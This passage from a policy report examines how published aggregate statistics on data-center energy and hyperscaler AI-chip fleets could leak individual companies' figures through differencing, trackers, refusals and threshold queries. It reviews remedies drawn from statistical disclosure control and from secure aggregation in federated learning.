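This minimum counts data centers, not companies, so all three sites in a category could belong to Amazon. It also applies only to the breakdowns of averages. The regulation sets no minimum for the national totals, although its confidentiality clause would presumably prevent publishing a total for a single site. Suppose a country has four data centers of 1 to 2 MW and one of more than 10 MW, with a total installed power of 60 MW. Anyone could work out from the published figures that the four smaller ones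 together have between 4 and 8 MW, so the large one has between 52 and 56 MW.

A reader might even recover an average that the Commission withholds. The main efficiency measure is power usage effectiveness, the total energy a data center uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. The national average weights each site by its energy use. Suppose that one type of data center uses 90 percent of a country's energy and has an average of 1.40, while the national average is 1.38. The only other type, whose average is withheld, must then have an average of

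(1.38 − 0.9 × 1.40) / 0.1 = 1.20.

The reader would need to get the 90 percent figure from another source, and rounding could shift the answer by almost 0.1. But the three-site minimum does not prevent the calculation.

Data centers in a small country can also be easy to identify from anonymous data. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, a 2025 study led by the consulting firm EY, used some of the reported data, which the Commission shared after the study team signed a declaration of confidentiality. The data left out names and gave locations only by country, and the study concluded that this raised no privacy issues. But the data also included each site's type, opening year, floor area and energy use. In a country with only a handful of data centers, the type and opening year alone might be enough to identify one.

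So far, incomplete reporting may be protecting companies more than the rules do. Only 15 percent of the estimated 123 Irish data centers, or about 18, supplied data for the first EU report. If the Commission published their combined energy use for 2023, subtracting it from the CSO's 6,339 GWh for the same year would give roughly what the rest used. That remainder would reveal little while it covers about a hundred sites, but as more sites report, it would come closer to the consumption of the last few that don't.

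### The dispute over confidentiality

The regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep all figures for individual data centers confidential, as information that affects the operators' commercial interests. In April 2026, Schmidt and Joyner reported in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that this clause came from the industry. The Commission's first draft had provided for publication in aggregated form. Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, then each proposed the same wording, which would also block requests under freedom-of-information rules. The final text included it almost word for word.

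Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause might break EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion, argued that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. In May, Joyner and Schmidt (2026) reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that 35 members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission to remove the clause.

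The Commission denied copying the lobbyists' text, according to The Star's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). An official told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission had, as usual, adopted a text reflecting the comments it received. People close to the matter said another reason for secrecy was that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. The Commission has some cause to worry, since only 36 percent of eligible data centers have reported. But the rest didn't report even though the confidentiality clause was there to protect them, so confidentiality isn't enough to make companies take part.

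The dispute is about access to individual figures that an authority already holds. With secure aggregation, a compute regulator would never hold such figures, so it could not release them in response to a request. Critics could object to that too, because nobody could later release a particular figure on the grounds that the public interest in it outweighs the company's.

The Commission has since moved towards publishing more about each site. A March 2026 draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), would amend the confidentiality clause to allow a public sustainability label for each data center. The label described in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026) shows the site's name, operator, location, size category, opening date and efficiency classes from A to G, but not its total energy use. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control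 on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the Commission put forward its rating scheme in September, subject to two months of scrutiny by the Parliament and the Council. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, gives 15 August 2027 as the date for the first labels.

The labels would make the existing totals easier to exploit, even without energy figures. In the example with four medium-sized data centers and a large one, a reader could look up which company runs the large one. In Ireland, anyone trying to attribute a rise in the CSO's quarterly series to a new site could look up the month it opened.

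## Several totals over different groups of the same providers

Suppose that a regulator keeps a compute register for four companies and answers any question about the combined fleet of at least three of them. Every answer then meets the usual minimum of three contributors. Using the estimates for the end of 2025, people could ask for five totals:

| Companies in the total | Missing company | Total (millions of H100-equivalents) |
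| --- | --- | --- |
| All four | none | 13.15 |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | Google | 8.15 |
| Google, Amazon, Meta | Microsoft | 9.75 |
| Google, Microsoft, Meta | Amazon | 10.65 |
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Meta | 10.90 |

Two totals are enough to reveal a company's exact figure to anyone, whether a rival or an outsider. The total for all four providers is 13.15 million and the total without Google is 8.15 million, so Google's figure is 5.0 million.

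The regulator could refuse to give the four-company total, but anyone can calculate it from the four totals of three. Each company is in three of those totals, so they add up to three times the four-company total: 39.45/3 = 13.15. Therefore

company's figure = (sum of the four totals of three)/3 − the total without that company.

For Meta this gives 13.15 − 10.90 = 2.25 million. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) uses the same four sums as an example and notes that someone who starts with no figures needs at least four sums.

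An insider can work out another provider's figure. Microsoft isn't in the 9.75 million total, so it can add its own 3.4 million to get the total for all four. If the regulator has also released the total without Meta, Microsoft can subtract that 10.90 million from the total for all four to get Meta's figure. Meta can find Microsoft's figure the same way.

| Totals released | What an outsider learns exactly | What insiders learn exactly |
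| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one total | No company's figure | No company's figure |
| All four, and one total of three | The missing company's figure | The missing company's figure |
| Two totals of three | The difference between the two missing companies | The two missing companies learn each other's figures |
| Three totals of three | The differences between the three missing companies | Every figure |
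| Four totals of three | Every figure | Every figure |

So the regulator can safely answer only one question, even if it cares only about exact disclosure.

### When totals determine a figure and when they only bound it

Each total is a linear equation in the companies' figures. A set of totals determines the target's figure if some weighted sum of them, with negative weights allowed, cancels out every other company and leaves only the target. Each total can be written as a row with a 1 for each company it includes and a 0 for each company it leaves out. With Google listed first, the four-company total is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the total without Google is (0, 1, 1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (1, 0, 0, 0), which is Google alone. If no weighted sum of the rows leaves only the target, the totals don't determine its figure.

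The test for an insider includes an extra row for the insider's own figure. If several companies share their figures, it includes a row for each of them. When there are as many independent rows as companies, they determine every company's figure. Fewer rows can still determine a single company's figure. For example, two equations with four unknowns were enough to determine Google's.

When the equations leave a figure open, they can still bound it, because no company can own a negative number of chips. Suppose that an outsider has the three totals without Google, without Amazon and without Meta. Subtracting them from each other shows that Google has 2.75 million more than Meta and 2.5 million more than Amazon. Putting this into the total without Google gives

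Microsoft = 13.4 − 2 × Google.

Google has at least 2.75 million, because Meta's figure can't be negative, and at most 6.7 million, because Microsoft's can't be either. Additional knowledge narrows this wide range quickly. If the outsider knows that Microsoft has between 3 and 4 million, Google must have between 4.7 and 5.2 million. For larger sets of totals, a linear program can find the range.

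The range has to be calculated separately for each insider, as an example in *A general formulation of the secondary cell suppression problem* (Daalmans and de Waal, 2010) shows. A statistics office withholds two figures in the same row of a table, and each figure belongs to a single company. An outsider can tell only that each is between 0 and 250, so the table passes the usual test. But the rest of the row shows that the two figures add up to 250, so each company can subtract its own figure to get the other's.

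Restrictions on the possible values can also turn a range into an exact answer. Shmatikov gives an example with yes-or-no data in the lecture slides *Query Auditing*. We could adapt it to a regulator that reports how many companies in each of three groups have a data center above a certain size. The count is one for W, X and Y, one for Y and Z, and one for X and Z. If the unknowns could be any numbers, these equations would have many solutions. Since each company either has such a data center or doesn't, the only solution is that W and Z have one and X and Y don't.

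### How ordinary breakdowns create the equations

A regulator can release such a set of totals without anyone asking about a particular company. *Magnitude tabular data* gives an example using production in an industry with three subsectors. The statistics office withholds the figure for one subsector because it is unsafe to publish, but releases the industry total of €56,600 million and the figures for the other two subsectors, €47,600 million and €8,002 million. Subtracting these two from the total gives the withheld figure, €998 million.

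With compute, the danger could come from several kinds of breakdown:

- By customer: a total for the hyperscalers that rent computing power to others and a total for all five differ by Meta's fleet, because Meta has no cloud division.
- By chip type: a total for all chips and a total for chips from outside suppliers differ by the chips that the companies design themselves, nearly all of which belong to Google and Amazon. Amazon could subtract its own and get a close estimate of Google's TPUs.
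- By region: if only Google and Microsoft had data centers in some country, a total for Europe and a total for Europe without that country would reveal their combined fleet there, and each could subtract its own.

In the chip and region examples, all five companies could be in both totals, so a minimum-participant rule would allow both to be published. But only two companies contribute much to the difference between the totals, so a regulator has to apply its rule to differences as well.

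Several breakdowns that each look harmless can also reveal an individual figure when combined. Dobkin and colleagues imagine nine political donors, sorted by industry, party, region and how much the administration favours them. Each sorting divides the donors into three groups of three, and the database gives only the group totals. The donors in the Northeast gave $90,000 and those in the sugar industry gave $120,000. The two groups share two donors, so the third sugar donor gave $30,000 more than the third Northeastern donor. Further comparisons link all nine donations, and from them a reader can calculate that the third Northeastern donor gave exactly $60,000.

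This works because the totals provide just enough equations for the nine unknowns. There are twelve totals, but each of the four breakdowns adds up to the same $930,000, so three are redundant and nine remain.

Individual companies' figures would be harder to work out from a compute register if it split each company's fleet among the categories. Google's chips in Europe and in Asia would then be separate unknowns, and the number of unknowns would grow faster than the number of totals. Breakdowns are more dangerous when they put each company entirely in one group, as in the donor example, or when a category has only one or two companies.

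### Why refusing small groups doesn't work

In *The Tracker* (1979), Denning, Denning and Schwartz studied databases that reject queries about small groups. Such a database also has to reject queries about very large groups, because subtracting a large group's total from the total for everybody gives the total for the small group left out. With *n* records and a minimum group size of *k*, it therefore answers only queries about groups of *k* to *n* − *k* records.

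Their example has twelve university employees and a *k* of 2. Somebody wants the salary of Dodd, the only female professor of computer science. The database won't answer a question about one person, but it will answer these two:

- The women's salaries add up to $90,000.
- The salaries of the women who aren't computer science professors add up to $75,000.

Dodd earns the remaining $15,000. Denning and colleagues call the group in the second question a tracker because it helps the questioner track down someone outside the group.

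This tracker works only for Dodd, but they also found a general tracker that works for anyone. It can be any group of between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* records, such as the seven men. The men's and women's salaries add up to $194,000. The questioner then asks for the total salary of everyone who is male or is Dodd ($119,000), and of everyone who is female or is Dodd ($90,000). Together, these two totals count Dodd's salary twice and everyone else's once, so Dodd's salary is $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000.

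Almost all databases have a general tracker, and Denning and colleagues found that guessing is usually enough to find one. Raising the minimum, *k*, helps little, because general trackers can exist until *k* is above a quarter of the records, and a version with two overlapping groups works up to a third. With a minimum that high, the database refuses most useful queries.

Trackers would threaten a register with a separate record for each data center, because it could have hundreds of records from only five companies. With one record per company, the rule is too strict for trackers to work. If there were four companies and a minimum of three, a group would need at least three companies and at most one, so the register couldn't answer about any group.

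Denning and colleagues conclude that a database can't offer both complete secrecy and exact statistics about whatever group the user chooses. Among other remedies, they suggest dividing the records into fixed blocks and allowing questions only about whole blocks, so that nobody can isolate anything smaller than a block.

### Limits on how far groups may overlap

Trackers and differencing both depend on groups that share most of their members. Dobkin and colleagues asked how much protection a database gains by limiting the overlap. In their model, every total has exactly *k* contributors, any two totals share at most *r* of them, and the attacker already knows *l* figures. The attacker then needs at least

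1 + (*k* − (*l* + 1))/*r*

totals to work out another figure.

To work out the target's figure, the attacker has to cancel out every other figure they don't already know, so each of those contributors must be in at least two totals. The first total has *k* contributors, of which at most *l* + 1 are the target or already known. The others must all appear again, and each further total can repeat at most *r* of them.

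This is useful for large groups. If each total covers 100 people and no two totals share more than 10, an attacker who knows one person's figure needs at least 11 totals to work out anyone else's. A database could therefore allow ten totals without revealing another person's figure.

For four companies, totals of three and a permitted overlap of two, the formula gives a minimum of two totals for an insider to find another company's figure. Microsoft needed exactly two to find Meta's. Lowering the permitted overlap to one would prevent this, but the regulator could then answer only one question, because any two groups of three out of four companies share two members.

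Even with a fifth company, the regulator could release only two totals of three companies if the groups may overlap by at most one. For example, one total could cover Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and the other Google, Meta and Oracle. Any third group would share at least two companies with one of these. No single insider could work out another company's figure exactly from the two totals, but the estimates could be very good. If Meta knew Oracle's fleet to within 10 percent, it could subtract that estimate and its own fleet from their group's total of 8.3 million and know Google's fleet to within about 2 percent.

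The regulator also couldn't release the five-company total of 14.2 million alongside the 10.9 million total for Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Subtracting one from the other leaves 3.3 million for Meta and Oracle, and each could then subtract its own figure to find the other's. With four or five companies, a regulator that releases the total for all of them can't also release a total for any smaller group from the same figures.

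### Checking each question, and what a refusal reveals

A regulator could use query auditing instead of a fixed limit on overlap. It would keep a record of its answers and check each new question against them. Before answering, it runs the linear test on the earlier totals together with the new one, taking each company in turn as the insider. It refuses to answer if any insider could work out another company's figure.

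For the four companies, this auditor would answer the first question and refuse any different one. If someone first asked for the total for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the regulator could never release the four-company total for that date, so it would do better to choose the most useful total itself before anyone asks.

Refusals based on the linear test reveal nothing about the figures, because the test uses only the list of companies in each group, so anyone could run it and predict the refusal. But the test detects only exact disclosure. If the auditor also checks how closely someone could estimate a company's figure, its decision depends on the hidden figures, and a refusal can reveal them.

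*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) addressed this problem, and the title of its 2013 journal version begins *Denials leak information*. Shmatikov's slides include an example from Nissim in which a user asks for the sum of three numbers and gets 15, then asks for the largest and is refused. The largest number would reveal anyone's figure only if all three were equal, since otherwise the user wouldn't know whose it was. The refusal therefore reveals that all three numbers are 5.

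The same thing can happen with compute. Suppose the auditor applies the p% rule with a published *p* of 15, and Microsoft asks for the total over Google, Microsoft and xAI. The auditor refuses, because xAI's 0.55 million is less than 15 percent of Google's 5.0 million.

Suppose Microsoft knows xAI's figure as well as its own. It can infer from the auditor's refusal that xAI's 0.55 million is less than 15 percent of the largest fleet in the group, which must therefore be above 0.55/0.15, or about 3.67 million. Microsoft has only 3.4 million, so the largest fleet must be Google's. Microsoft then repeats the question with a small cloud company added, whose fleet it knows to be 150,000. The auditor refuses again, because 0.7 million is still less than 15 percent of Google's 5.0 million. Microsoft now knows that Google has more than 0.7/0.15, or about 4.67 million. This lower limit is within 7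 percent of Google's true figure, and Microsoft found it without receiving any totals.

Kenthapadi and colleagues' remedy is for the auditor to decide whether to answer without looking at the data. Shmatikov explains that an auditor is "simulatable" if somebody who knows only the questions and the earlier answers could reproduce its decisions. The auditor checks every set of figures that fits the earlier answers and refuses if the new answer would be unsafe for any of them. If three numbers are known to sum to 15, they could all be 5, and giving the largest would then reveal all three. The auditor therefore refuses to give the largest whatever the actual numbers are, so the refusal reveals nothing about them.

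The drawback is that the auditor refuses many questions it could safely have answered. Under the p% rule, a strict simulatable auditor would refuse every total, because before the first answer the third company in a group might have no chips, which would make the total unsafe.

A regulator could avoid this by applying the p% rule to public estimates instead of the companies' real figures. Everyone could then predict the decision, so a refusal would reveal nothing new. But the estimates may be wrong. The public estimate for xAI may be much too low, for example, and the regulator might then refuse to release a total that was safe. An estimate that was too high could lead it to release an unsafe total.

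*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead describes an auditor that works out everything each refusal reveals and treats it as known when considering the next question. With this method, the auditor could have taken account of the 3.67 million limit before it refused Microsoft a second time.

### Changing groups in federated learning

The closest modern parallel is federated learning, in which a server trains one AI model with data that stays on many devices. In each round, the server sends out the current model, some of the devices improve it with their own data, and the server combines their versions. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of those versions to the server. This protects each device within a round, but different devices take part in different rounds, so the server gets sums over different groups.

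In *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021), So, Güler and colleagues studied what the server can learn over many rounds. If users 1, 2 and 3 take part in one round and only users 1 and 2 in the next, the difference between the sums is roughly user 3's model. The difference would be exactly user 3's model if the models hadn't changed between the rounds. They often change little late in training, when further rounds hardly improve the model.

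They simulated 120 users, and the server chose 12 of them at random in each round. After almost 120 rounds, the server had enough equations to isolate a single user's model, assuming the models had stopped changing. They also proved that if the server picks a fixed fraction of the users at random each round, it can almost certainly recover every model after as many rounds as there are users. The probability of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of users grows.

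So and colleagues then tested whether this works when the models still change a little. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits across 40 users, with 8 taking part in each round. Late in training, they used least squares to find the individual models that best fitted all the sums, and recovered the users' models with very small errors.

Their remedy resembles the fixed blocks that Denning and colleagues suggested. The server sorts users into batches that either take part together or stay out together. With eight users in four pairs and two pairs in each round, there are six possible groups, and the server can never separate the contributions of the two users in a pair. Any method with this guarantee must use such batches, as So and colleagues also proved.

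Batches reduce the choice of groups, and if one member drops out, the whole batch has to stay out. In the simulations with 120 users, the cost was small unless the batches were large:

| Batch size | Possible groups of 12 | Accuracy on an image-recognition test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (random choice) | about 10¹⁶ | 64.6% |
| 3 | about 91,000 | 64.8% |
| 4 | 4,060 | 65.0% |
| 6 | 190 | 65.0% |
| 12 | 10 | 55.7% |

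More recent work confirms that better cryptography doesn't remove the problem. *When Secure Aggregation Falls Short* (2025) describes ordinary secure aggregation as "short-term privacy", which covers one round but not necessarily several, and proposes a longer-lasting method for satellite networks. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) proves that, over many rounds, the servers in its protocol learn only the sum from each round. *Quantum ring all-reduce* (2026) proves something similar for a quantum protocol, even when some participants collude. Neither guarantee prevents anyone from subtracting one sum from another. Adding noise would help, but *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) shows that privacy loss still accumulates from round to round.

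### What carries over to a few companies

*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) distinguishes the cross-silo setting, where a set of clients keep their records between rounds, from the cross-device setting, where many devices come and go. Hyperscalers are closer to the cross-silo setting. A regulator could reasonably expect five companies to take part every time, which would avoid the accidental changes of group that So and colleagues studied.

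A fixed group also has a practical advantage. In the protocol of *Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation via Code-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (2026), participants can reuse their encryption keys from round to round only if the group stays the same.

The batching method that So and colleagues use works poorly for a small group of cloud providers. It protects users against a server that contributes no data of its own, so batches of two are enough. But a provider in a batch of two could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's, so the smallest useful batch here is three. A regulator would therefore need six providers to form two batches. With five, it has to put them all in one batch and release only the overall total.

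The companies' figures also change much faster than a model does at the end of its training. Suppose the regulator releases the four-company total of 13.15 million, then Google drops out and the other three grow by 35 percent before the next quarterly total, roughly in line with the growth of total AI computing capacity, to reach 11.0 million. Subtracting the new total from the old one would give Google 2.15 million, less than half its true figure.

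A competent rival would correct for the growth first. If it could estimate that the other three companies grew by between 30 and 40 percent, it would divide the new total by 1.3 and by 1.4. This gives the three companies between 7.9 and 8.5 million in the earlier quarter, and Google between 4.7 and 5.3 million. Even with that much growth, the rival could work out Google's earlier figure to within about 6 percent after Google missed one quarter.

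## A yes-or-no answer on whether combined compute has crossed a threshold

A regulator that only wants to know when the industry reaches a certain size doesn't need the exact total. It could publish a threshold bit instead, such as whether the five hyperscalers together own at least 14 million H100-equivalents. At the end of 2025 they owned an estimated 14.2 million, so the answer would have been yes.

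A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and less if people expected it. If a rival thought beforehand that "yes" had a probability of *P*, the answer carries an average of

−*P* log₂ *P* − (1 − *P*) log₂(1 − *P*) bits.

A yes-or-no answer gives an average of 1 bit of information if both answers were equally likely, 0.47 bits if one had a probability of 90 percent, and 0.08 bits if one had a probability of 99 percent. It can at most double a rival's chance of guessing a company's exact figure. The rival can prepare one guess for "yes" and another for "no", but before the answer is known, neither is more likely to be right than the rival's single best guess.

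### What Microsoft learns from one answer

Microsoft has 3.4 million H100-equivalents, so after a "yes" it knows that the other four have at least 10.6 million. If it is sure that Amazon, Meta and Oracle together have no more than 6.4 million, about 10 percent above their estimated 5.8 million, then Google must have at least 4.2 million. Knowing the exact total would raise this lower limit only to 4.4 million, because the total exceeds the threshold by 0.2 million.

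A "no" would give an upper limit. The other four would have less than 10.6 million, and if Amazon, Meta and Oracle had at least 5.2 million, Google would have less than 5.4 million. In general:

- after a "yes", Google has at least: threshold − Microsoft's figure − the most the other three could have
- after a "no", Google has less than: threshold − Microsoft's figure − the least the other three could have

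An outsider has to estimate Microsoft's figure too, so with the same 10 percent margin, a "yes" shows only that Google has at least 3.9 million. Even Microsoft learns nothing about Oracle, because Google, Amazon and Meta could have the whole 10.6 million between them.

The lower limit of 4.2 million adds little, since public estimates already put Google above about 4.1 million. But the answer also makes some figures within the public range more likely than others. Suppose again that Microsoft can estimate each rival's fleet with an independent standard error of 10 percent, and that its estimates happen to be centred on the true figures. The table shows how the answer would change the error in its estimate of Google's fleet at different thresholds.

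| Threshold (millions) | Answer | Probability of that answer beforehand | Average information in the answer (bits) | Microsoft's error about Google afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Yes | 99.98% | 0.002 | 10.0% |
| 13 | Yes | 97.5% | 0.17 | 9.6% |
| 14 | Yes | 63% | 0.95 | 7.9% |
| 15 | No | 90% | 0.45 | 9.0% |

The exact total would reduce Microsoft's error to 5.8 percent, so a yes-or-no answer at the 14 million threshold gives Microsoft half that improvement. Microsoft would learn almost nothing from an answer at a 12 million threshold, but a regulator with the same estimates would also learn almost nothing.

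A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit on average, but an unexpected answer can reveal much more. If the answer for a threshold of 13 million were "no", Microsoft would have to lower its estimate of the total by about 1.4 million and its estimate of Google's fleet by almost 1 million.

### Searching by moving the threshold

If people can choose the threshold and ask again about the same date, they can find the total by binary search. They start with a range that must contain the total, ask about its midpoint and keep the half that fits the answer. Suppose that everyone knows the total is between 10.8 and 17.2 million:

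| Question | Has the total reached | Answer | Remaining range (millions) | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14.0 million? | Yes | 14.0–17.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 15.6 million? | No | 14.0–15.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 14.8 million? | No | 14.0–14.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 14.4 million? | No | 14.0–14.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 14.2 million? | Yes | 14.2–14.4 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 14.3 million? | No | 14.2–14.3 | 0.1 |

Six answers narrow a range of 6.4 million chips to 0.1 million, and four more would narrow it to about 6,000. Narrowing a range from width *W* to width *w* takes log₂(*W*/*w*) answers, rounded up. After six answers, Microsoft can estimate Google's fleet almost as well as if the regulator had published the total.

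A regulator could reveal just as much without letting anyone ask questions. If it reported every quarter whether the total had reached 13, 14, 15 and 16 million, it would in effect publish the total rounded down to the nearest million.

### Searching by changing one's own figure

Fixing the threshold at 14 million doesn't prevent a binary search if an insider can change its own input and run the computation again. Suppose Microsoft reports *m* million. The answer is "yes" if the other four have at least 14 − *m* million, so Microsoft can test any level it likes by choosing *m*. It starts with its true figure and the range from the last example, minus its own 3.4 million:

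| Run | Microsoft reports (millions) | Others' combined figure needed for a "yes" | Answer | Remaining range for the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.4 | 10.6 | Yes | 10.6–13.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 12.2 | No | 10.6–12.2 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 11.4 | No | 10.6–11.4 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 11.0 | No | 10.6–11.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 10.8 | Yes | 10.8–11.0 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 10.9 | No | 10.8–10.9 |

Microsoft ends up knowing as much as it would after six questions with a moving threshold, but now it is the only company that does. The other companies see four false "no" answers and don't know that Microsoft caused them. After the second run, for instance, Google would subtract its own 5.0 million from the threshold and conclude that the others have less than 9.0 million, when they actually have 9.2 million.

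Cryptographic protocols don't usually stop a provider from entering a false figure, because they keep the inputs secret without checking that they are true. In *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations*, Ah-Fat and Huth (2018) study "deceitful" attackers, who enter a false figure to learn more from the output. For each figure it could enter, such an attacker calculates how uncertain it would still be about the target's figure, averaged over the possible outputs. It then enters the figure that leaves it least uncertain.

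Their example has an attacker X, a target Y and a spectator Z, each with a whole number from 1 to 30. The protocol reveals

*x*(2*y* + *z*) + 2*z*.

If X enters 2, this becomes 4(*y* + *z*), which reveals only the sum of the other two numbers. If X enters 15, it becomes 30*y* + 17*z*. Dividing this by 30 leaves a different remainder for each possible *z*, so X can work out *z* and then *y*.

*Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (Ah-Fat and Huth, 2019) gives a quick way to measure the difference. For weighted sums like these, with every input equally likely, the attacker's chance of guessing the target's number depends only on how many different outputs are possible. An input of 2 allows 59 outputs from 900 pairs of numbers, so the chance is 59/900, or about 7 percent, compared with 3 percent for a blind guess. An input of 15 gives a different output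 for every pair, so the attacker always guesses correctly.

A provider learns the most from a yes-or-no answer by reporting a figure that makes "yes" and "no" equally likely. Microsoft has 3.4 million and expects the others to have 10.8 million. If the threshold were 13 million, it would get an average of 0.17 bits of information by reporting its true figure, but could get a full bit by reporting 2.2 million. At a threshold of 14 million it would gain little by lying, since its true figure already gives 0.95 bits.

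A yes-or-no answer reveals less than a sum in a single run, but it gives insiders a reason to lie, because how much they learn can depend on the figure they enter. Baccarini and colleagues showed that with a plain sum, an insider learns the same amount whatever it enters.

### What the date of the first "yes" reveals

Suppose everyone reports honestly and the regulator asks once a quarter whether the total has reached 14 million. The answer is "no" for the third quarter of 2025 and "yes" for the fourth. The fourth-quarter total must then be at least 14 million, and can exceed it by no more than one quarter's growth.

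At Emberson's growth rate for worldwide capacity, about 35 percent a quarter, the total would be between 14.0 and 18.9 million H100-equivalents. A rival with sales data can narrow that range. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2025, or 65.5 percent of the leading suppliers' shipments, so those suppliers must have shipped about 4.5 million together. If the five hyperscalers bought 71 percent of that, the share of existing compute that Epoch AI attributes to them, they added 3.2 million. The total would then be between 14.0 and 17.2 million, the same range as after the first question in the binary search.

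From this, Microsoft could conclude only that Google has between 4.2 and 8.6 million. The upper limit is useless, because no serious estimate is that high. More frequent answers would make it much more useful:

| Answers published | Range for the total after the first "yes" (millions) | Microsoft's range for Google (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every quarter | 14.0–17.2 | 4.2–8.6 |
| Every month | 14.0–15.1 | 4.2–6.5 |
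| Every week | 14.0–14.25 | 4.2–5.65 |

The weekly range for Google is almost as narrow as the range of 4.4 to 5.6 million that Microsoft could calculate from an exact total of 14.2 million.

Sales data are an imperfect guide to when the answer will change. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that suppliers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. If the regulator counts only installed chips, a rival that relies on sales could be off by three months or more in working out which deliveries pushed the total over the threshold.

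The range also widens as the industry grows. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the five companies would have added about 6.4 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as three quarters earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments of them between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents. This gives a rival one reason to suspect that Google accounts for a large part of any recent growth.

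The dates when the total crosses thresholds also give a rough growth rate. Suppose the total passes 14 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 28 million in the third quarter of 2026. It doubled in between two and four quarters, so it grew by an average of 19 to 41 percent a quarter. That range is too wide to be much use to a rival that follows Nvidia's results.

### Rules that limit the search

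The simplest defense is to fix the threshold in advance. The companies could inspect the program and check that nobody, including the regulator, can change the number. This would prevent anyone from finding the total by trying different thresholds, without making the answers less accurate, but the threshold would soon be out of date. Once the total has passed 14 million, every further answer is "yes" unless fleets shrink, and the regulator can't tell 15 million from 50 million. The regulator could instead announce a series of thresholds at the start, such as 14, 28 and 56 million. With thresholds this far apart, the answers alone couldn't narrow the total to better than a factor of two, though the dates when the total crosses each threshold would reveal more.

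Running the computation only once per period would make a search by input much slower. The other companies' fleets would grow between runs, and the insider could only estimate by how much. If errors in that estimate widened its range by 0.5 million each quarter, six answers would narrow a range of 6.4 million to about 0.6 million instead of 0.1 million. More answers would never bring the range below 0.5 million, because at that point each quarter would add as much uncertainty as the next answer removed.

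A fixed threshold would end the search even sooner. By the middle of 2026, the four companies other than Microsoft together probably had more than 14 million chips. The answer would then have been "yes" whatever number Microsoft reported.

Running the computation only at the end of each quarter can delay the answer by up to three months. If the total passes 14 million early in January, the regulator finds out at the end of March, by which time the total could be more than a fifth higher. The regulator would also have to refuse to repeat a run when a company finds a mistake in its own entry. Otherwise a company could deliberately enter a wrong figure whenever it wanted a second answer. A wrong answer caused by an honest error would therefore stand until the next quarter.

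A regulator that needs to repeat a run, for example after a technical failure, could require each company to publish a cryptographic commitment to its input beforehand. The commitment hides the figure and prevents the company from changing it later. The protocol would accept an input only if it matched the commitment. Microsoft could then repeat the computation as often as it liked and always get the same answer.

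This wouldn't stop Microsoft from committing to a false figure. With a threshold of 13 million, it could still report 2.2 million instead of 3.4 million and get its full bit of information from the answer. To deter this, an auditor would have to open some of the commitments later and compare them with purchase records. If the companies report honestly, commitments don't make the answer less accurate, but the companies have to settle their figures before the run, so the answer leaves out any chips that arrive in the meantime.

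The regulator could also keep the answer to itself. The protocol can deliver its output to one party only, so the insiders would learn nothing from the computation, whatever they entered. The regulator would still get a prompt and exact answer. But if it imposes new duties on the companies when the total passes 14 million, they can infer a "yes" from the new duties and, until then, a "no" from their absence. Waiting a random number of months before acting would obscure when the total passed 14 million, but it would also delay the new duties. Secrecy also defeats the purpose if the regulator wanted the answer to reassure the public or another government.

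### Adding noise to the threshold

Another option is to make the answer unreliable near the threshold. Ah-Fat and Huth (2018) propose adding a random "virtual input" that no participant knows inside the protocol. They prove that this never makes the target's figure easier to infer, whatever the attacker enters. If the designers know what the attackers already believe, they can choose the noise distribution that gives the most privacy for a given loss of accuracy.

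Suppose the regulator adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 million to the total before comparing it with 14 million. After a "yes", Microsoft's error in estimating Google's figure would be 8.6 percent instead of 7.9 percent. But the regulator would get the wrong answer 31 percent of the time if the total were 14.2 million, though less than 1 percent of the time if it were 15 million. The noise also helps only if the number of runs is limited, because with new noise in every run, an insider could repeat the computation on the same figures and see how often the answer was "yes".

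The sparse vector technique uses differential privacy to limit what all the answers reveal together. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. The designers choose a privacy budget ε (smaller means more private), the largest change Δ in one company's figure that they want to hide, and the number *c* of "yes" answers they will allow.
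2. The protocol adds random noise to the threshold once and keeps the result secret. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 2Δ/ε.
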